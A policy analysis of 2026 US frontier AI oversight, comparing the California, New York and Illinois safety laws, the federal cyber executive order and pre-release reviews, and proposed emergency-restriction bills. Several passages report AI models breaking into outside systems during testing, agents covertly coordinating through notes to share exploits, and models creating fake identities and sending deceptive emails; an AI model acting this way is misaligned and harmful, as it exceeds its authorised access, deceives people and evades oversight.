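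Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, with details such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This gives the state some information about models that the public cannot yet use.

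Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reportable incidents are:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
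- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

These definitions leave out many near misses. If a model broke into another company's computers and caused $20 million in damage without hurting anyone, its developer would probably not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes. Ziosi and colleagues write that frontier models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. They want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

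SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who wins a retaliation suit can recover attorney's fees.

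Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which applies only to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of these companies. A fine that small is unlikely to deter a company from hiding something embarrassing, though an official finding that it had lied about safety might drive customers away.

### How New York and Illinois differ

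The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use California's computing and revenue thresholds and repeat its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents almost word for word. They also require much the same frameworks and transparency reports. The table shows where the three laws differ.

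| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that one occurred |
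| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years, with a share of the office's costs | Every year, with a share of the agency's costs |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
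| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Federal standard accepted instead | For incident reporting | For incident reporting, with copies sent to the state | For the whole Act, if the federal standard requires equivalent audits |

In New York and Illinois, a large developer must file a disclosure statement naming its main owners and contacts to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The requirement is closer to registering a business than to licensing a model, since neither state requires officials to approve the model. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

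The largest difference is that Illinois requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor with expertise in frontier safety and no financial interest in the company. The developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copying.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with its duties, including the promises in its own framework, but does not have to decide whether the model is safe. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. Illinois therefore gets an independent check on compliance, but its officials may not see all the evidence, because the report they can request may also be redacted.

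All three states would accept some federal rules in place of their own. California's emergency office, for example, can designate a federal incident-reporting standard at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer could then follow the federal standard instead, though breaking it would also violate California law. The standard could be either a statute or a guidance document, so a federal agency could in principle end much of the duplication without waiting for Congress, provided its requirements were strong enough for the states to accept.

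### Other states

By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had frontier oversight laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) examined those three states. Connecticut's new law is broader, covering subjects such as AI companions and layoffs, but the law firm O'Melveny notes that it also protects frontier AI whistleblowers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

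Support for such laws extends beyond Democrats. The American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. In Illinois, the frontier bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk SLG. However, all three states with frontier oversight laws have Democratic governors, and Republicans have so far been more willing to regulate chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control that had passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products that year.

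### Enforcement so far

Only California's law has been in force long enough to be enforced. In August 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI over an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. His office said the state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta said that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

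In mid-November California sued OpenAI. Bonta alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he also accuses it of making deceptive claims about safety. California still has to prove these allegations.

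California could have brought its public nuisance claim even if SB 53 had never passed, because public nuisance is an old, general legal doctrine used against conduct that endangers a community. The case is therefore better evidence that states can investigate a frontier developer than that frontier AI laws work. It also suggests that developers would still face action by state attorneys general if a federal statute displaced only those laws.

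On the federal side, the Justice Department's first intervention against a state AI law, in xAI's Colorado case, did not involve a frontier law.

### Do the duties conflict?

Lawyers disagree about how consistent state laws are now that Illinois has passed its own. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), see an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a national compliance standard in practice.

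The statutes mostly support Davis Wright Tremaine's view. None of them forbids anything that another requires. Suppose a developer realizes on a Monday morning in 2027 that a critical safety incident has probably occurred. If it sends the same facts to all three states by Thursday morning, it will meet the New York and Illinois deadlines and be well within California's. It can also publish one safety framework for all three states and hire one auditor to satisfy Illinois.

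State regulation creates some duplication. A large developer will have to deal with three sets of officials, file ownership details in two states and pay part of the administrative costs in both. For a company with at least $500 million in revenue, this is more a nuisance than a serious obstacle, though fees and legal work could grow as more states join.

Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, objects in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that rules for the largest models also affect the small companies that build products on them. This is plausible, since a developer might pass on its costs or delay a release. But the frontier laws don't require those small companies to file reports, and the cost of one more report should be tiny when spread across a large developer's customers.

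The better objection is that state laws may diverge. New York's new office can write rules requiring additional reports, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027. In December 2026 California lawmakers were proposing to place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). New York voluntarily brought its law closer to California's, but other states may not do the same.

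California and Illinois share a version of this worry about local rules. California's SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. Their legislators evidently preferred one statewide rule to dozens of local ones. They could oppose federal preemption without contradicting themselves only because Congress, unlike the state legislatures, has not supplied a rule to replace those it would remove.

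### Effects beyond the state's borders

Supporters of a national standard also object that a few states are governing everyone else. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center thinks California, New York and Illinois may well shape national policy, because they have large economies and many developers will probably follow the strictest common standard. OpenAI has come to see some merit in states shaping national policy. Engine reports that the company endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar efforts, and called the process a kind of "reverse federalism".

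People in other states did not vote for these laws, but they lose little from them. A published safety framework is as useful to someone in Ohio as to someone in California. Their lack of a vote would be a stronger objection if California required developers to train their models differently. SB 53 does hold a developer to its framework, which can affect training and release, but the developer writes that framework.

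The legal objection relies on the dormant commerce clause, and *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* makes it hard to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, and nearly all the pork Californians ate came from other states. The producers argued that states may not pass laws that in practice control business elsewhere, even if those laws treat local and outside companies alike. The Court rejected that rule, partly because many ordinary state laws affect conduct in other states.

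The frontier laws look legally safer than the pork law in one respect, because developers mainly have to document precautions they chose themselves, whereas farmers had to change how they raised pigs. A developer could still ask a court to apply the *Pike* test, since the justices in *Ross* disagreed about how to use it but did not abolish it. The developer would need evidence of the laws' cost, which the December 2025 order and the White House framework both lack.

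Some details are more open to legal challenge. New York limits its law to models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, but California's SB 53 has no similar clause. A Texas company that used a powerful model only in its own offices and had no customers in California could reasonably argue that California cannot demand summaries of its internal risks. This matters less because several of the leading developers are based in California and nearly all of them sell there.

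New York also exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state, but not at universities elsewhere. Courts are suspicious of such local preferences, but this one would matter only if a university outside New York trained a model above the computing threshold. Under the Act, if a court strikes down one provision, the others should remain in place.

### Testing staff and classified information

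The most serious objection is that state officials generally lack access to classified information, such as how a particular weapon works or which military networks are vulnerable, and some dangerous capabilities are hard to judge without it. The National Security Agency has its classified tests, and Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, notes that under the federal voluntary framework developers could also give federal officials access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. None of the three state laws gives state officials a comparable chance to test an unreleased model.

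Defenders can reply that states can require companies to publish their own test results without running such tests themselves. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state as a "test bed" whose disclosures could supply the information needed for later policy. SB 53 also lets California pass incident reports to the federal government, so federal experts could examine a danger that state officials did not understand.

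This works only if the disclosures are true, which a state with few experts may struggle to verify. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Until it has one, officials will depend heavily on employees who report problems and on documents obtained through investigations. Illinois will also have auditors. New York's Act provides for neither auditors nor whistleblower protection, so its new office will depend more on what developers choose to tell it, unless it uses its rulemaking power to ask for more.

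Outsiders will be able to fill little of this gap. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from public-records requests in all three states, and developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon could itself be dangerous. But it also makes it harder for voters to find out whether the rules are working.

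States have also left most military questions to the federal government. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. States have little say over how the Pentagon uses a developer's model, but they can ask the developer how it guards against a catastrophic cyberattack.

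## The case for executive action under existing national security powers

The Trump administration wants federal security agencies to use their existing powers to work directly with developers. These agencies hold classified information that state officials lack. They gained a new reason to act quickly in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company limited its release.

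CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* quotes Anthropic's claim that Mythos could exploit "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic shared the model only with selected partners, and OpenAI soon previewed a similar one, GPT-5.5 Cyber, to its own selected group. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and then-Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called financial executives to an urgent meeting about what Mythos could do to their industry. NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access* reports that the model also alarmed the intelligence community.

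Releasing such a model in stages can help defenders. If the model can find a serious flaw in a popular browser, for example, the browser's maker could use a month of early access to find the flaw and send out a fix before attackers use the same model to exploit it. The administration thinks the government should help decide who gets early access.

The White House fact sheet on the June executive order presents it as a partnership, contrasting President Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's "working hand-in-hand with American industry". Cooperation is also faster than legislation. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a review process, and the White House says they met the deadline. The FRONTIER Act, introduced nine days before that deadline, has not advanced since. Agencies can also adjust a classified threshold as models improve, without new legislation.

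Speed is a persuasive reason for executive action in an emergency. If a company plans to release a model next month that can break into hospital computers, a law passed next year will be too late. Speed is a weaker reason to keep improvising after the emergency has passed.

### From a 90-day review to a 30-day one

Some officials wanted to go beyond cooperation. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The administration also seemed to be considering a requirement that companies share models with the government before release. The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted both ideas.

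By May the administration had drafted an order that relied on voluntary sharing but gave the government 90 days with each model. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, then canceled the event. Newsday quotes him as saying the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". David Sacks, who had by then left his job as Trump's AI adviser, had also raised concerns about the order's effect on the industry.

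Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. CSIS found it largely similar to the leaked draft, except for a shorter review period of 30 days. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks secured the shorter period, kept the framework voluntary when others were pushing to make it mandatory, and got agreement that the order would apply only to advanced models.

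Shortening the review from 90 days to 30 matters a good deal commercially. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July and began releasing GPT-6 eight weeks later, so a 90-day review could have outlasted the gap between two of its flagship models. But 30 days may not be long enough to find the dangers, and the Congressional Research Service lists a review that is too short among the ways the order could miss risks.

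### What section 3 of the order says

The rules on frontier models are in section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It assigns the work to the Treasury, to the Pentagon acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and to Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They must consult the Commerce Department and several White House officials. The process has five steps:

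1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process, a set of tests that measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
4. If the model does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
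5. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that will get early access, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

The order clearly assigns the threshold decision to the NSA director. It is less clear about who rules on a particular model, although Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes that to be the director's decision too.

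The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer gave the government access for a month and then its partners for another month, it would comply with the order, but its ordinary customers would wait two months.

The threshold also depends only on cyber capability. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet it, whereas the California, New York and Illinois laws cover biological weapons as well as cyberattacks.

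Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only what officials may do under section 3 and leaves their other powers intact, although a White House official later described the order as barring such requirements. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal authority and adds that the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. A developer that felt forced to seek permission therefore could not sue under the no-licensing clause.

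Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers in a letter that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

CSIS had reasonably expected the order to change little in practice, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, examine their models before release. But by the end of June, officials were asking for much more than a chance to run tests.

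### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners, instead of widely as it had planned. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed the model the day before with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

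The limited preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). It is not entirely clear how much control officials had over the list. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), mentions only trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI simply notified officials. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that customers needed government clearance, and that in practice OpenAI supplied names and officials gave feedback.

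Altman's comments suggest that the feedback carried weight. In a post quoted in teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6*, he accepted extensive safety testing but added, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI also argued in its announcement that this sort of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept good tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

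The case for holding the model back was reasonable but not overwhelming. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack. It did not build a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI rated it below "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its safety policy. OpenAI said it was phasing the release partly because such tests cannot cover every way of using a model.

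CAISI then did more testing, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had cleared the model for release, and OpenAI released it to the public two days later. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick, Bessent and other officials (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*), but he did not say what they were. He supported government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

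The review was fairly quick, since the public waited 13 days after the preview began. But without published criteria or an account of the changes, no outsider could tell whether it had removed a serious danger or just delayed a product. Nor could outsiders judge whether officials had treated OpenAI fairly compared with its competitors.

The White House denied having approved anything. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes an official who said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". But Smillie reports that OpenAI said it had received approval from US government leaders.

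### A framework for a few companies

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August they briefed those companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and told them the government would not publish the framework.

The order requires a classified benchmark but does not classify the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official who, when asked about this, said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that officials did plan a public event to promote the framework later that month.

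Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees would be limited from accessing" it. Nolan takes this to include the developer's own staff. If so, a company that submits a model may have to stop using it internally for a month, which is a substantial burden for a voluntary program.

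Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible. This makes sense for testing the product customers will get, but it is too late to catch dangers that arise earlier. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing them. According to an account by OpenAI researchers that Nolan describes, AI agents working on security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository in early May, and eventually used it to share partial exploits and divide up the work.

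*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) notes that Anthropic had confirmed three similar break-ins by its own models. Meta then disclosed one that happened during a cybersecurity evaluation run by an outside firm.

Government testing can go wrong in the same way. In July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during cybersecurity evaluations at Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. The actions included creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The Congressional Research Service also warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

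The framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. According to Axios, it explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. The exemption covers the Chinese open models that most worry Washington, although their developers would probably not have joined a voluntary American review anyway. American companies with open models avoid a possible delay, but customers may come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open models to the framework, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

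A company that officials did not brief may not know enough to volunteer and may have trouble predicting whether a model it is training will qualify. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, wrote that "secret, voluntary rules" could not regulate such an important technology.

On 9 September, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organizations asked Trump to publish the framework. They included groups that rarely agree about regulation, such as Public Citizen, a consumer group, and Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. They accepted that officials might have good reason to withhold some parts, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure, which Congress would also need in order to write a law on the subject. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026),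 in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

National security explains only some of this secrecy. Publishing the benchmark could show attackers which techniques work, or help a developer keep a model just under the threshold. An attacker seems much less likely to benefit from knowing which officials take part in a review, what they may do with a model while they have it, or how a company can dispute their conclusions. Limits on what officials may do with a model matter because the agencies reviewing models also want to use them. On 5 June Trump signed a separate memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff.

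### GPT-6 and the autumn releases

GPT-6 Astra was a harder test of the cooperative approach because it was more dangerous than GPT-5.6. It was the first model that OpenAI (2026) rated Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find previously unknown flaws and potentially exploit them in well-protected systems.

The government reviewed Astra before its release. In early September Altman called the review a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026), consistent with his July prediction that the next review would go more smoothly. On 3 September OpenAI gave the model to some cybersecurity customers and promised most paying customers access within days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the strongest cyber features would stay with a small group of trusted testers.

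This release was also staggered, but it is hard to tell how much of the caution came from Washington. OpenAI's safety policy called for stronger safeguards on a Critical model in any case. The company had also paused some model development for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Geo News' *OpenAI begins rollout of powerful new AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). At the end of September it halted the release of another new model over safety concerns.

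The order does not require the government or a developer to disclose whether a model has gone through review, what the tests found, or whether officials asked for changes. This also applies to the later autumn releases, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. California's SB 53 requires transparency reports that may reveal a little about outside testing, but it does not require publication of the government's own findings.

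### The September accord

On 29 September Trump signed a further voluntary agreement at the White House with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

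Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the four layers of protection the companies agreed to: controls on their models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. An outside auditor would check whether the controls worked, and a committee of each company's board would consider the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He planned to appoint someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over the whole effort.

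Unlike the June order, the accord would let auditors look at how a company runs its tests and secures its unreleased models, which is where the summer's break-ins began. But Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. The accord also has no stated penalty for a company that breaks its word, although the Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat a false public promise as deceptive.

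Illinois's audit requirement is stronger than the accord's because it comes with publication duties and fines. The accord sends the auditor's findings to the company's own directors. It leaves room for stronger measures, stating that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Amodei, who had been calling for a slowdown in AI development, said after the meeting that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

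On the day of the signing, Trump promised that he would "never stifle" the technology and praised the companies for "self-policing", but three months earlier his officials had been reviewing the names of individual OpenAI customers.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics call the arrangement de facto licensing, meaning that developers wait for government consent although no law requires it. Adam Conner, who also wrote the October article on the framework's open questions, makes the fullest version of this charge in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the government's steps add up to a licensing system, although no single step created one. Officials decide what standards a model must meet, who can have it early and when the public gets it. In his view, the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened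 every other developer, which is why OpenAI agreed two weeks later to a request it disliked.

People on the right have made the same complaint as the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that often opposes Trump. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, calls the system a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and thinks it could be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, says an "informal" licensing regime began when Mythos arrived. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a neutral guide for companies from the law firm Ropes & Gray, also warned in June that the voluntary steps could "harden into de facto compliance expectations".

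The White House is right about the law, since no federal statute required OpenAI to get a license before releasing GPT-5.6. Some of the facts also support its account. Axios's source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the action against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of OpenAI's cooperation. Developers also have their own reasons for caution. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, before any federal review process existed, so a limited release is not always evidence of government control.

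OpenAI's handling of the GPT-5.6 release is nevertheless hard to describe as a free choice. The company wanted a wide launch and said publicly that it disliked the alternative, but accepted it because it thought this was the quickest way to wider access. It made changes during talks with cabinet members and went ahead once it believed they had agreed. It also knew that Commerce had just forced a competitor's models off the market. For those two weeks the government's consent worked much like a license, whatever officials called it. The evidence on GPT-6 Astra is weaker, because the company's own policy could explain much of what happened. If a developer released a covered model over officials' objections and they did nothing, that would be clearer evidence that developers are free to choose.

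Some critics accept that the government may need to stop a release. Conner allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. His main worry is that officials could misuse an unpublished process. For instance, they could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while allowing a release by a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Both examples are hypothetical, and he has no evidence that either has happened. The first would be hard to defend, because the order's stated purpose for trusted partners is to protect critical infrastructure. But if the list stayed secret, there might be nobody able to object.

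Voluntary review can also leave a company with less protection than a formal requirement would. Biden's 2023 order included mandatory information-sharing, and technology groups threatened to challenge it in court before Trump revoked it. A company that is refused a license can ordinarily demand reasons and ask a judge to review them. If officials only make a request, the company can decline, but it may have nothing to challenge in court until they use one of their stronger powers against it.

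## The case for a statute that both empowers and limits the executive

Federal officials may someday need to stop a dangerous model within days, but Congress has never written a statute for that purpose. In 2026, officials relied instead on procurement and export laws, and on requests that developers found hard to refuse. Supporters of the fourth position want Congress to replace this improvised approach with a law that specifies who may restrict a model, on what evidence and for how long, and that lets the developer challenge the decision in court.

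The Center for American Progress, which calls the current arrangement de facto licensing, argues that Congress may have to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models. It would pair that power with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to override a restriction. These safeguards would apply "regardless of the authority used", so officials could not avoid them by citing an export-control law.

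The congressional override would protect developers less than it seems to. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, and a president who had just restricted a model would probably veto a law lifting the restriction. An expiry date protects a developer better, because the restriction ends unless officials justify it again.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports a similar combination of powers and limits. His company has an interest in the limits, because both the Pentagon and the Commerce Department have acted against it. Supporters of such a statute disagree mainly about how easily the government should be able to block a model.

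### Four proposals for blocking a model

Two bills introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 contain detailed emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the successor to the Great American AI Act. The AI Kill Switch Act is from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

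Senate negotiators discussed a third proposal in September but published no text. Anthropic circulated a fourth in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. The Next Web described the draft's main terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
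| Who decides | Secretary of commerce | Secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA | Not publicly settled | A court, at the government's request |
| What triggers a block | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A serious incident that has already happened | A judgment that the model is unsafe | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| What officials must show | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding | That the incident occurred; the bill sets no standard of proof | Not publicly settled | Enough to convince the court of the risk |
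| Route to court | Federal district court in Washington, normally only after a final order | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order | Federal court | The court rules before any block |
| Effect on state law | Bars new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | No general preemption clause | Overrides state AI laws | Overrides some state laws |

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

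The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but could ignore the advice. The bill's text, which accompanies LegiScan's record of it, lays out these steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and serves a provisional order on the developer. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
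2. The order takes effect at once. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must rule within 30 days of the request.
3. At the hearing, the secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The secretary may choose the hearing officer.
4. The provisional order expires after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
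5. To keep the restriction in place, the secretary must issue a final order with a written finding of fact. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it repeatedly, but only with a new finding based on current facts.
6. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Every order would have to list what the developer must do to get it lifted. Commerce would send each order to Congress within three days and publish final orders with sensitive details removed. A developer that disobeyed would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

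Officials who wanted to compel a delay like the one OpenAI accepted for GPT-5.6 would therefore have to put their reasons in writing.

The main weakness is how long a company must wait for a court to review the evidence. Suppose Commerce serves a provisional order on 1 March. If the company requests a hearing that day, it will get a decision by 31 March, and the order will expire by 7 April. If it waits until the last day to ask, the order can last until 15 April. Those 45 days are long enough for a competitor to release a new model, and no court could review the evidence during that time. If Commerce then let the order lapse without issuing a final one, no court could review it afterwards either.

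The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power itself, or the secretary's authority, violates the Constitution. The exception does not clearly cover a claim that a particular order punishes a company for its speech, as a California judge found the Pentagon had done to Anthropic. A court might read the restriction narrowly and hear such a claim anyway, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to the bill.

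The definition of an imminent catastrophic risk is also broader than the word "imminent" suggests. It covers "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable and material chance of a disaster. A secretary could therefore argue that a model capable of helping someone make a pathogen presents such a risk today, even if nobody is trying to make one. A judge might demand more, but the text doesn't clearly require an attack or accident to be close.

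In return for the emergency power, the bill would limit the rest of the executive branch. No official, "including the President", could use any other means to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any such attempt would be unenforceable, and a developer could sue over it.

This limit depends on the reason officials give. They could argue that the clause did not apply because they were restricting a model over a smaller danger, or to keep it from foreign customers. The Pentagon could still exclude a supplier to protect its own systems. An informal request like the one OpenAI received was never enforceable, so a court ruling to that effect would not change its legal force.

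### The duties that come before an emergency

A power to stop models is of little use if officials do not know which ones are dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would give them more information than the state laws do. A developer would have to report unauthorized access to a model's weights, or a loss of control, within 72 hours. California requires a report of either only if it leads to death or injury, so the federal bill would cover many near misses that California's law leaves out.

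The under secretary would also set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, after publishing a proposal and taking comments. California lets developers decide how strong their frameworks are, whereas federal officials could require them to promise more.

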